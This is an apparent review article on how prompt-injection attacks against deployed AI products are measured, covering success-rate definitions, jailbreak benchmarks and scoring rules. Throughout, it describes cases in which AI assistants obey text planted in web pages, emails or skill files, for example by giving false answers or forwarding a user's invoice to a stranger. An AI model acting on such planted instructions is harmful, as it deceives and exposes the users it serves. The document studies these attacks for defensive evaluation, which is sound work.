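# Measuring prompt-injection attacks on deployed AI products: success rates, user susceptibility and reproducibility

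## What is being measured when a live AI product is attacked

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or the user. It became a practical problem when companies began building language models into search engines, email programs, browsers and programming tools, which read web pages, messages and files that strangers can write to. These services, called LLM-integrated products, combine a model with instructions, retrieved content, tools, filters and a user interface.

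A researcher can show that an attack on a live AI product is possible by making it work once. Measuring the attack requires finding out how often it works, how often it deceives the person using the product, and whether another team could check the figures a year later. The answers depend on exactly what the researchers attacked, so it helps to identify the product's parts first.

### The parts of a product

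A live AI product is built around a model, which receives text and continues it. Before the user types anything, the developer gives the model instructions in ordinary language that describe what the application is for and how it should answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these the system prompt. Retrieved content is material the product fetches while running, such as search results, an open web page or a stored document. Tools are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model requests them, such as running a search, making a payment or sending an email. If the software feeds the results back to the model and lets it choose the next step, the product is an agent. Filters are separate programs, often models themselves, that inspect inputs or outputs and can block them. The interface determines how much of this the user sees. Engineers call the code that connects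 these parts a harness or scaffold.

In a harmless example, a man has a recipe for lentil soup open in his browser and asks the built-in assistant for a shopping list. Someone who can edit the recipe page has added an instruction for AI assistants to include a jar of honey on every list. The harness combines the developer's instructions, the man's request and the page's text into one text. A filter checks it and doesn't flag the added instruction. The model then writes the list, which may or may not include honey. If the product has a shopping tool, the model may also use it to add honey to the basket. Depending on the interface, the man sees the basket change or sees only the list. He then either questions why honey was included or buys it.

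*Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the model's step in an attack as a formula. Let P be the developer's instructions, U the user's request, E the external content and f the model. The product's answer is f(P + U + E), where the plus sign joins texts. The attacker changes only E, making it E′ by adding an injected task and an attack instruction, which is wording meant to make the model put the injected task ahead of the user's. The model receives a single text with no firm boundary between instructions to follow and material to read. NIST also attributes the weakness to the merging of the instruction and data channels. The formula leaves out the filter, the tool, the interface and the user, and the attack can still fail at any of them.

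### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the product's own user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions and needs only the ability to send queries. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in content the product reads. This attacker needs control of some resource, such as a page or a document, and NIST points out that the person harmed is often the user.

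A direct attacker sees every answer and can rephrase until something works. Whoever edited the recipe page normally sees no answers, doesn't know what the next visitor will ask and can't choose when the attack happens. If the visitor asks how long cooked lentils keep, the assistant doesn't write a shopping list, so the instruction to add honey to it has no effect. The success of an indirect injection therefore depends partly on what an unsuspecting user does, and any test has to supply that user's request.

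### Why the product is a different test object from the model

The evidence suggests that testing a model alone does not reliably predict how a product built on it will behave. Cui and colleagues gave the same models two sets of developer instructions. One set had seven classic language-processing tasks of the kind used in earlier laboratory studies, and the other had 30 system prompts from a public collection for OpenAI's GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. With Llama 3, attacks succeeded on average 11.86% of the time against the laboratory tasks and 32.04% against the real system prompts, reaching 65.95% against the most vulnerable prompt. The two other models were also more vulnerable with the real prompts. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because real prompts are often broad and put few limits on what users may ask, so an injected task can pass for a second request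 from the user.

To avoid harming live services, however, this study did not attack any products. The team ran the published instructions on models it chose and left tools out. The "37 real-world applications" in the abstract are 37 sets of instructions, seven of which are the laboratory tasks. The experiment isolates the effect of one part of a product, its instructions, which alone nearly tripled the rate.

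The attack success rate also depends on the harness. *ClawSafety* (2026) reports that attacks on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded 40.0% of the time in the OpenClaw harness and 48.6% in Nanobot. The most effective route in OpenClaw was a skill file, which the agent loads with system-level trust, but in Nanobot email succeeded more often than skill files (62.5% against 50.0%). *TRACER* (2026) reports that the same injected content influenced a model more or less depending on the channel label wrapped around it, even before any training against injection.

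In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as agents that use a computer's command line. On cases where attacks succeeded often, stricter wording in the prompt cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while external safety filters left it at about 44%. They claim their absolute rates only for the one harness used in the main test, and they report the task, the harness, and the step and cost budgets alongside each model's name.

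Changing the harness may even change how models rank, though the best example comes from outside prompt injection. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking conduct rules. One of them, qwen3.8-flash-next, ranked first in a harness with a reviewing step (93.6% of cases correct) and last in one where it could reach the rules only through search (82.1%). Each combination of model and harness had 156 cases, the intervals of models ranked next to each other overlap, and another model showed no harness effect. The evidence is too limited to establish a new ranking, but it is a reason to distrust rankings from a single harness.

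A success rate "for a model" is always a rate for that model inside some harness. Outsiders usually can't see what a commercial product's harness contains.

### The attacks on Bing Chat

*More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), the study that named indirect prompt injection, relied mainly on a synthetic application, a chat program the researchers had built from an open-source library and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model. Its mock tools for searching, reading the open web page, fetching web addresses, sending email and looking up contacts returned content the team had prepared, and none could reach a real system. The expanded version, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, published by a security workshop in November 2023, covers applications built on GPT-4, code-completion engines and Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant.

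In the synthetic application, planted text led the program to try to get the user's name and pass it on, to take further instructions from a remote source, to carry an instruction across a reset in its memory, and to forward a message to everyone in the address book. The visible sign of success was often a harmless reply in a pirate accent. In one demonstration, the planted text made up only 34 of the 1,865 tokens (the word pieces in which models process text) in the model's input, or 1.8%. However, the older model was bad at getting people to reveal their names and often did not follow the injected instructions, and the team found it hard to keep the model under remote control over several exchanges.

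Many of the attacks on Bing Chat targeted the answer the user reads. Greshake and colleagues got the assistant to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, to summarise articles wrongly and to avoid *The New York Times* as a source. In one session it cited an unrelated article to support the claim that the newspaper had lost its credibility. Other attacks made the assistant run out of time before it answered. An instruction not to use the search function "often succeeded, although not consistently", which is about the closest the paper comes to reporting a success rate. Without the injection, Bing Chat correctly summarised one of the articles it had summarised wrongly, but the researchers could not tell whether the error came from the planted text alone or also from the conversation that followed it.

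The researchers did not put this text on the public web, because it might have turned up in other people's sessions and harmed them. Instead, they planted it in local HTML files, which Bing Chat's sidebar could read. The test therefore shows what the assistant does once it reads a planted page, but not whether Bing's search would have found and chosen that page. Because the researchers avoided public pages, they ran one attack that depended on the search index only in the synthetic application. They believed that attacks through public pages would work in principle, and they cited anecdotes of people who had written instructions for Bing Chat into their personal pages.

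GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, adds fragments from recently visited files to the text the model sees, so a comment planted in one file can alter the suggestions in another. This worked with two files open, but the same injections lost much of their effect when the team embedded them in larger applications. Presumably a larger project has more fragments to fit into a limited space, so the planted one either never reaches the model or has little influence among so much other code. Researchers outside the company could not tell which, because the rules for selecting fragments are proprietary.

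### From the limits of the study to three quantities

Greshake and colleagues report no success rates, because a chat session develops as the user responds and there is no single answer to score. Whether an injection takes effect depends on what the user asks first, and whether the manipulation holds depends on the follow-up questions. A fair count would also need many generations for each attack, with varied prompts and topics. They left this to later work and reported only their impression that the prompts often worked on the first attempt at writing them. This is good evidence that an attacker needs little skill, but it can't be converted into a success rate because they did not report how many attempts failed.

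They did not test any users either. Some of the false answers were easy to spot, and some requests for personal information were so blunt that a person might well have hesitated, so they called for user studies to measure how deceptive the attacks are. They also lacked access to Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT's plugins.

The researchers published the code of the synthetic applications and every prompt they had used on Bing Chat, with screenshots, but warned that nobody could guarantee an exact reproduction. Outsiders cannot control Bing Chat's text-generation settings, and its environment keeps changing. They called the exercise a "moving-target evaluation". NIST notes more generally that an evaluation measures vulnerabilities at a particular moment.

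These gaps define three separate quantities. Attack success is how often planted text makes the product do what the attacker wants, though the denominator of that rate is harder to define than it looks. User susceptibility is how often users miss the compromise or act on the product's output once the attack on the model has worked. Reproducibility is whether another team can later obtain the reported result with its own test. Access to a product determines whether anyone can measure these quantities for it.

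In an invented example, 1,000 visitors to the recipe page ask for a shopping list, the assistant adds honey to 300 of the lists, and 60 of those 300 visitors buy it. Attack success is 30%, user susceptibility is 20%, and 6% of all visitors end up with honey. Quoting the 30% as the share of people deceived would exaggerate it fivefold. If a second team runs the test six months later and finds honey on only 100 of 1,000 lists, the two percentages are not enough to explain the drop. The developer may have updated the product, the first team may have miscounted, or the second team's visitors may have worded their requests differently.

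Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Counting jars of honey is a valid way to test whether the assistant follows planted text about groceries, but a poor way to test whether an attacker could steal a password. Repeatability means getting the same result from the same test on an unchanged system. A test can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Repeatability is a weaker requirement than reproducibility, because one team can meet it in an afternoon with its own equipment.

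The 2023 study had to trade reproducibility against validity as a test of a real product. In the first version of their synthetic application, the researchers set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, to make runs more alike. Others can download the code and repeat the tests. But the public does not use that application, and the researchers could not build in the defences of commercial products because companies mostly keep them secret. Testing Bing Chat was more valid as a product test because it had whatever defences Microsoft had given it, but the researchers could not fix its settings or stop it from changing.

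"Reliability" has two meanings here. A product is reliable if it consistently does what its users ask, whatever a stranger has written on the page, while a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same figure. An assistant that adds honey at random on 30% of runs is an unreliable product, but 1,000 independent runs will measure that fault quite reliably. As long as the product stays the same, about 95 in 100 such batches would give a figure within three percentage points of 30%, whereas a single run can only give 0% or 100%.

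## What an attack success rate estimates

A test of 1,000 runs can estimate a 30% success rate quite precisely, but the rate depends on what researchers count. In the recipe example, the assistant added honey to 300 of 1,000 shopping lists. The attack succeeded 30% of the time if they count lists, but 100% of the time if they count goals, because the attacker had a single goal and reached it at least once. Researchers publish both figures as the "attack success rate".

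*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the share of all inputs sent to a system that produce a failed response. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the name is misleading because the rate reflects the share of attack goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. This is true of the studies it examines, which concern jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse), but at least one large study of prompt injection divides by the number of attempts.

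### The quantity behind the number

A reported attack success rate is an estimate computed from one set of runs. Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand, the true quantity it should approximate, as the probability α that an attack carried out under stated conditions succeeds on a goal drawn at random from all the goals of interest. Four choices determine α, and changing any of them can change its value even when the product stays the same.

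Researchers choose which attacker goals to include and how much weight each gets. For the recipe page, they might count only attempts to add groceries, or also attempts to send the list to a stranger. They also choose the conditions: what the attacker knows, controls and can spend, how the product is set up and, in an indirect injection, what the user asks for. Finally, they choose a success criterion, such as whether honey only has to be on the list or has to reach the basket. A judge applies this criterion, sometimes wrongly. In the paper's terms, the goals, conditions and success criterion together make up the threat model.

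The remaining choice is aggregation, the rule that turns the results of many attempts into a single figure. Suppose an attacker has two templates that each work on a different half of 100 goals. The rate is 100% if a goal counts as reached when either template works, but 50% if the researchers report the score of the best single template. Chouldechova and colleagues found both calculations in the literature under the name "Top-1". They also found that some rates came from attacks scored on the same goals they were tuned on, while others came from attacks scored on new goals, which is a harder test.

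### When two rates can be compared

The paper's argument starts with a hypothetical result. A team tests its new attack and an older one on the same system and gets success rates of 65% and 40%. This shows that the new attack succeeded more often in this test. To claim that the new attack is *better*, the team must also assume that the result extends to goals it never tried and that the success rate is a good measure of what "better" means.

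Anyone who takes those steps is using the two estimates to compare two estimands, so the estimands have to be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues call this condition conceptual coherence and explain it with a medical trial. If doctors compared survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one, the new drug would look good even if it did nothing. Enrolling more patients would make the estimated difference more precise, but it would still be misleading.

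Each rate must also validly measure its own estimand. A rate can be invalid because the test uses the wrong goals. A 2024 study by Chu and colleagues used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the "political activities" category with OpenAI's usage policy. They judged complying to be a clear violation for one request, borderline for seven and plainly allowed for two. Answering an allowed request raises a model's attack success rate even though the model did nothing wrong. A rate can also be invalid because the judge makes mistakes, especially if it makes more of them on one product than on the other.

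Running the same test on both products does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer has trained the newer version of a product on the test's material, the test no longer measures the same thing. A valid comparison also does not require identical procedures. The paper's example is a check for toxic speech in Canada, which needs one definition of toxicity but separate procedures for English and French. Similarly, researchers could compare an email assistant with a browser assistant without planting the same text in both, if they used a common definition of success and attacks of similar strength, although it is hard to match the strength of the attacks.

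The paper presents the two conditions as jointly sufficient for a meaningful comparison, and comparable estimands as necessary. The argument for comparable estimands is persuasive, but the validity condition is stricter than a simple ranking requires. If a judge misses one in five successful attacks on both products and never reports a false one, both rates are a fifth too low but their order is correct. However, a researcher can rely on this only after checking that the errors are equal, and few studies report their judge's accuracy separately for each system.

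Two success rates can be compared without having identical estimands, as long as the comparison supports the claim someone wants to make. The paper's appendix discusses the common practice of ranking types of harm by success rate. If the requests for each type come from real use of a product, the difference in rates describes what happens among its users, and the comparison makes sense. If the researchers wrote the requests themselves and happened to write easier ones for one type, the difference may only reflect how difficult the requests were.

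### One attempt or many

Aggregation matters most when researchers try each goal more than once. Let p be the one-shot rate for a goal, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays fixed, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The at-least-once rate is the probability that this does not happen:

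1 − (1 − p)^k

The at-least-once rate rises with the number of attempts, even if the product gets no weaker. If p is 1%, the rate is about 10% after 10 attempts, passes 50% at the 69th, and reaches 63% after 100 and 98% after 392.

The formula fails if the attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure raises p as the attempts go on. If a product always gives the same answer to the same text, sending that text 100 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once.

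It also applies to one goal at a time, while a published rate usually averages over many. Suppose that product A has a 1% one-shot rate on every task. Product B always fails on one task in 100 and never fails on the others. A test with one attempt per task gives both an expected rate of 1%, but they differ greatly under other rules:

| Rule for counting a task as broken | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
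| A single attempt succeeds | 1% | 1% |
| At least one of 100 attempts succeeds | 63% | 1% |
| All of 100 attempts succeed | practically 0% | 1% |

The last row uses a rule from *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. The expected rate is then the average of p^k over the requests, so it falls as k grows, while the at-least-once rate rises. The rule suits someone who wants to know whether an attack is dependable. B is the weaker product under this rule, but A is much weaker under the at-least-once rule.

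For a given average one-shot rate, the at-least-once rate is highest when every task is equally vulnerable, as in product A, and lowest when each task either always fails or never does, as in product B. If the average one-shot rate is 1%, the at-least-once rate after 100 attempts can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 63%. The two products also need different repairs, because B has one faulty task to fix, while the tasks that happened to fail in A are no more vulnerable than the rest.

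In an indirect injection, the attempts are often visits by different people. Suppose 100 visitors ask an assistant to do the same task with a planted page open. With product A, the attacker expects one victim and has a 63% chance of getting at least one. With product B, if the task is picked at random from the 100 tasks, the attacker also expects one victim, but has a 99% chance of getting none and a 1% chance of getting all 100. An attacker who needs only one stolen password cares about the chance of at least one success, while a visitor cares about the one-shot rate for their own task.

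Real systems fall between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of one-shot rates across goals with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After many attempts, the at-least-once rate is then approximately

1 − C · k^(−a)

where C is a constant and a reflects how many goals are close to immune. The more such goals there are, the smaller a is and the more slowly the rate climbs. To move from n attempts to a larger number N, one multiplies the share of unbroken goals by (n/N)^a. Suppose that attackers have broken 60% of the goals on each of two systems after 100 attempts per goal. If a is 0.4 for one system, its rate at 1,000 attempts should be about 84%. If a is 0.1 for the other, its rate should be about 68%.

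In tests with 100 attempts per goal, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction. A naive method had an average error of 12.04 points. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed with more attempts. An attack that makes small random changes to its text had a lower success rate than the ADV-LLM attack on a single attempt, but a higher rate with 15 attempts per goal.

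The paper's formula tends to 100% as the number of attempts increases, because a beta distribution gives the attack some chance of success on every goal. If a product's filter or permissions make certain goals impossible, as with 99 of product B's 100 tasks, the formula will eventually overstate the danger. The paper warns that the fitted values are specific to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of goals, and may change with any of them.

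### Old jailbreaks, recounted

Chouldechova and colleagues apply their argument to published comparisons of jailbreaks. The jailbreaks target versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model whose parameters anyone can download, so the rates are weak evidence about products now in use, but the comparisons are useful here for their arithmetic.

A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues compared its own method, Generation Exploitation, with an established rival, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 respectively. The new method took eight responses to each request under each of 49 text-generation settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge assessed it. The rival method refined its text over 500 steps and then took a single response. The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests that succeed at least once in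 392 attempts, while the 0.31 is the share that succeed in a single attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

To see how much the counting contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. On the same version of Llama 2, the one-shot rate was about 0.2 under nearly all settings, below the rival's 0.31. The figures come from separate experiments, so they don't establish that the rival was better, but they remove most of the reason to believe it was nearly three times worse. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have counted the rival as successful if any of 392 texts from its 500 steps succeeded.

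Huang and colleagues could reply that the number of responses is a poor measure of effort. Refining a text over 500 steps takes far more computing than generating a single response, and an attacker with a fixed amount of computing might well prefer to draw 392 samples. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it changes the claim from success per attempt to success per unit of computing. A test of that claim would have to give both methods the same amount of computing.

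The repeated experiment also contains a real counterpart to products A and B. Raising the sampling temperature barely changed the average one-shot rate until the highest values, but the at-least-once rate over 49 responses rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which makes at least one success in 49 responses much more likely. In the smaller version of Llama 2, the average also rose more noticeably, so this explanation fits some models better than others.

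A 2024 study by Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models. Each jailbreak had about 50 attempts at each request, but the baseline, the plain request with no jailbreak, had one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts as well, at a high temperature of 2.0, on a Llama 2 model that was among the safest in the original study. The plain requests reached a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 0.88 ± 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6.

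The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so the small gap between them means little. High temperatures also produce more garbled text, which a judge may mistake for compliance, and someone attacking a commercial assistant usually cannot set its temperature. The result still undermines the original study's one-attempt baseline. If asking the plain question 50 times works about as well as an elaborate jailbreak, comparing the jailbreak with a single plain attempt makes it look far more effective than it is.

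Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. When they tried each of 50 plain requests once against Llama 2, none succeeded under any of three judges. After 100 attempts at each request, the success rate was 100% under a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and 50% under one that assessed the content of the answers.

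The same team reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number of attempts. On Vicuna, another older model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the other attack by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 responses and the other only one. When each could collect at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack could run, so the limit on responses may not account for the whole swing. The tests used 50 requests, and the team does not claim that the results are statistically significant.

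### What goes in the denominator

Prompt injection studies also have to choose what to divide the number of successes by. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was a public contest to plant text that would make AI agents take harmful actions without revealing it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in the contest, which is 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts or 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

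An attempt was one try against one model in one scenario. The contestant saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Someone who fails nine times, then succeeds and submits only the success, has a success rate of 10% by attempts and 100% by submissions. The rate by submissions partly measures how well contestants recognise their own successes, while the rate by attempts counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, although no judge looked at it. The team used attempts for its headline rates and explained the difference, so readers can calculate both.

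The gap between models is much smaller when attack success is measured by scenario rather than by attempt. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust, a 17-fold difference. But contestants broke Claude at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini in all 37, which is less than a threefold difference. The comparison by scenario may matter more to a developer choosing a model for an agent that strangers will attack persistently.

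Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, the earlier formula implies that contestants would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. Together, the two measures suggest that the model's weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios, as product B's were. The calculation is only approximate, because attempts were unevenly distributed and contestants learned as they went.

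The team also built a set of 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model and ran them against all the models. The success rates ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are higher because the denominator excludes the thousands of attempts that had failed against every model. The ranking also changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, was no longer the most vulnerable. Most of the attacks in the set had first succeeded against the more vulnerable models, so a different selection could have changed the ranking again.

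The success rates depend on which models and scenarios contestants chose to attack, as well as on the models themselves, so none of these figures is the probability that an attack on a product in use will succeed. Dziemian and colleagues say that because effort was so uneven, nobody should read the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment.

Sometimes the numerator and denominator use different units. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and found a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases, or 1.2% of prompts. It did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which users would want to know because responses are what they receive. If each of the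 four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, that rate would be between 0.24% and 1.2%.

Kaur also argues that when an attacker learns from each try, the whole series counts as one trial, as when an expert sends 100 messages and adjusts each one based on the last answer. A second trial requires another attacker who starts with no knowledge of the first attempt. On this view, the Arena's 271,588 attempts amount to far fewer independent trials, though still enough to show large differences between models.

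Researchers can avoid much of the trouble by publishing the number of attempts and successes for every goal. Readers can then calculate the average one-shot rate and estimate the at-least-once rate for any smaller number of attempts. They cannot convert between these rates from a single percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

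### When one success is enough

Some red teamers, who attack AI systems to find their flaws, would say these concerns are irrelevant to their work because they are trying to prove that a flaw exists, which takes only one success. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. Their objections apply to red teaming that produces rates for comparison, and they consider the search for unexpected failures valuable even when nobody measures how often they occur.

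One success is enough when the claim is that something can happen. Greshake and colleagues did not need a success rate to show that planted text could make Bing Chat deny Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize. A single success also refutes a developer's claim that its filter stops every injection. A flaw that could empty a bank account may deserve repair however rarely it occurs. The success must be genuine, so Kaur requires that someone reproduce it. If a procedure reports a false success 5% of the time, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the behaviour by about 20. Finding nothing hardly changes those odds when the behaviour is rare, because the test would usually miss it even in a capable system.

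A single success cannot show how often an attack works, which of two products is safer or whether the developer has fixed the flaw. A test with no successes also cannot show that a product is immune. By the formula for repeated attempts, an attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success has a 59% chance of failing every time in 520 independent attempts.

Kaur nevertheless finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. The calculation measures how far a result shifts the odds between two hypotheses, that a system's failure rate is p and that it is half of p. With 520 prompts and p at 1%, a clean result gives 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the lower rate, because the hypotheses predict about five failures and about three. When p is 0.1%, a clean result still favours the lower rate, but a single failure favours the higher one and is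 the stronger evidence by a factor of 1.7. Neither calculation affects the claim that a reproduced failure can happen.

A developer needs to know how often an attack used to work to judge whether a repair has stopped it. Suppose the recipe page's owner shows the assistant's developer one list with honey on it, and the developer changes the product and tries the page again. If the attack used to work 30% of the time, a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the change worked, because 70% of attempts failed before it. Ten failures in a row would be stronger evidence, because they would have only a 3% chance of happening if the change had no effect. If the attack used to work 1% of the time, even 100 failures in a row would have a 37% chance of happening without a repair.

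## What counts as a successful attack

Two people scoring the recipe test would rarely disagree, because they only have to check whether honey is on the shopping list. Products that can take actions are harder to score, because the same run can count as a successful attack under one reasonable rule but not under another.

Suppose a woman asks her email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction for the assistant to forward her latest invoice to an outside address. The product's filter lets the message through. The assistant sends the invoice and then stops, so the woman never gets her summary. The file turns out to be a blank template she had saved under the wrong name, and the stranger learns nothing from it.

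| Rule for counting a success | This run |
|---|---|
| The planted text gets past the filter | Success |
| The assistant's answer repeats the planted text | Failure |
| The assistant attempts to send the invoice | Success |
| The invoice reaches the stranger | Success |
| The invoice reaches the stranger and the woman gets her summary | Failure |
| The woman suffers a loss | Failure |

The rules for counting an attack as successful can't be ranked neatly from weak to strict, because an assistant can forward an invoice as instructed without repeating the planted text. It can also repeat the text without obeying it, for instance to warn the user.

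### The rules researchers use

*AttackEval* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it gets past the defence and reaches the model, whatever the model then does. This measures only the filter, so a product could have an attack success rate of 100% even if its model ignored every planted instruction.

Other tests check whether the model produces a fixed phrase chosen by the attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this test in *The Attacker Moves Second* when they attacked a defence called StruQ, because StruQ's developers had used it. A fixed phrase is easy to check for and shows that the attacker can control the output, but a model that prints the phrase might still refuse to send an invoice.

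*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) scores the actions a model attempts. The researchers run only the model turn that follows the planted text, and a program compares the model's tool call with the one the attacker wants. The right tool is worth 0.4 points, and the arguments, such as an email's recipient and attachment, are worth the other 0.6. A total above 0.99 counts as a success. The test ends before any tool runs, so the success rate includes emails that a confirmation window would have stopped. An assistant that acted on the planted text in a later turn would count as a failure.

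*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scored completed actions on nine simulated websites. One program checked whether the agent had finished the user's task. Another checked whether it had met the attacker's goal and whether the result was still in place at the end of the run. A third looked for harmful changes that appeared during the run and then disappeared. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that WASP, an earlier test of web agents, also separates partial progress from completion.

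### How the rule changes the rate

For content planted in web pages, Huang and colleagues recorded separately whether the agent clicked the planted link or button and whether it met the attacker's goal. A run in which the agent clicks but goes no further counts as a success only by the first measure.

An agent may start on the attacker's goal but lack the skill to finish it. In *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated tasks in which agents use office, banking, travel and messaging tools, models that were poor at users' tasks often failed at the attacker's goal too, even when the injection had worked. If only completed attacks count as successes, such a model looks secure. Switching to a more capable model could then raise the success rate even if the new model were no more likely to follow planted text. Counting attempts therefore reveals more about the model, though less about the whole product,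 than counting completed actions does.

Success rates also depend on the kind of goal. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), an attacker that could revise its text made up to 64 attempts at each task. Some goals required only a change to the assistant's answer, and others required a change in an application. Against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the attacker achieved 40.57% of the answer goals and 7.90% of the application goals. The figures were 81.43% and 28.52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 97.00% and 91.41% for Kimi K2. Sonnet 5 was about half as vulnerable as GPT-5.5 on answer goals but less than a third as vulnerable on application goals. The overall success rate against Sonnet 5, 30.66%, would have been lower if the test had included more application goals.

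*On Task, Off Track* (2026) separates harmful outcomes from merely incorrect ones. The attackers planted goals close to the user's own task. In runs where GPT-5.6 Sol reached the planted text, they steered it to a merely incorrect outcome 13.7% of the time and to a harmful one 2.1% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues used two definitions of success for the same human attackers. In their contest, over 500 participants planted text in AgentDojo's simulated tasks and won points only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's task. In the main paper, the team counted any attack that completed the attacker's task, whether or not the agent also completed the user's, because it had scored its automated attacks that way. The email run described above would have counted as a success in the paper but earned a contestant no points.

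Every attack that meets the platform's rule also meets the paper's, so switching to the paper's rule cannot lower the number of successes. The appendix gives contest rates as the share of submissions that the organisers accepted as successful, which suggests that they applied the platform's stricter rule. The contest rates and the automated results may therefore be based on different definitions of success.

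Requiring both tasks favours attacks that a user is less likely to notice, since a missing summary might alert the woman. Counting only the injected task suits cases like the theft of the invoice, where the attacker succeeds whether or not she gets her summary. The joint rule also makes the measured success rate depend on the agent's competence, because the rate can't exceed the share of runs in which the agent finishes the user's task. In ANGLER that share averaged 44.4% under attack, so a joint rule would have capped the average success rate at that figure. A defence that made the agent worse at its job would lower the joint rate even if it blocked no injections.

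Counting only the attacker's goals leaves out the harm to users when an attack stops an agent from completing their tasks, whether or not the attacker gains anything. The agents in ANGLER completed 61.9% of users' tasks without attacks, and the attacks reduced this by 17.5 percentage points.

### Microsoft's severity classes

None of these tests measures loss, which depends on what the stolen file contains and what the thief does with it. Microsoft's security team sorts reported flaws in AI systems using a severity classification that comes closer to measuring it. The classification defines prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact".

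Microsoft rates a flaw Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It rates the flaw Important if the attack needs some action from the user, such as a click. It lists manipulation of the generated output as a separate impact. False or offensive content comes under another part of the policy, where Microsoft decides whether an issue is in scope but doesn't rate its severity.

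The invoice attack would probably be Critical if the assistant processed incoming mail by itself, and Important if the woman had to approve the outgoing message. The blank template would make little difference, because the classes depend on what a flaw lets an attacker do. If an assistant only gave a false answer about Albert Einstein, as Bing Chat did in 2023, the flaw would be classed as manipulated output.

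The policy's requirement of a named impact is useful for measurement. Researchers who adopted it would have to show that data left the account or that the assistant performed a privileged action, not just that it gave a strange reply. The severity classes do not measure how often attacks succeed, although the security team also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

### Program checks and language-model judges

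Researchers then apply the chosen rule to thousands of runs, using a program, a language model or a person. A program checks recorded events against a written condition, such as whether the outbox contains a message to a certain address. This check gives the same result every time and does not depend on the agent's account of what it did. When the attack's goal is something like a misleading summary, which no simple condition captures, a language model or a person has to read the output and decide whether it meets a description.

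Program checks can also score attacks incorrectly. The scoring in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* compares text arguments by the characters they contain, ignoring their order. If a payment tool takes the account number as text, a number with its digits rearranged gets the full score, even though the money would go to the wrong account.

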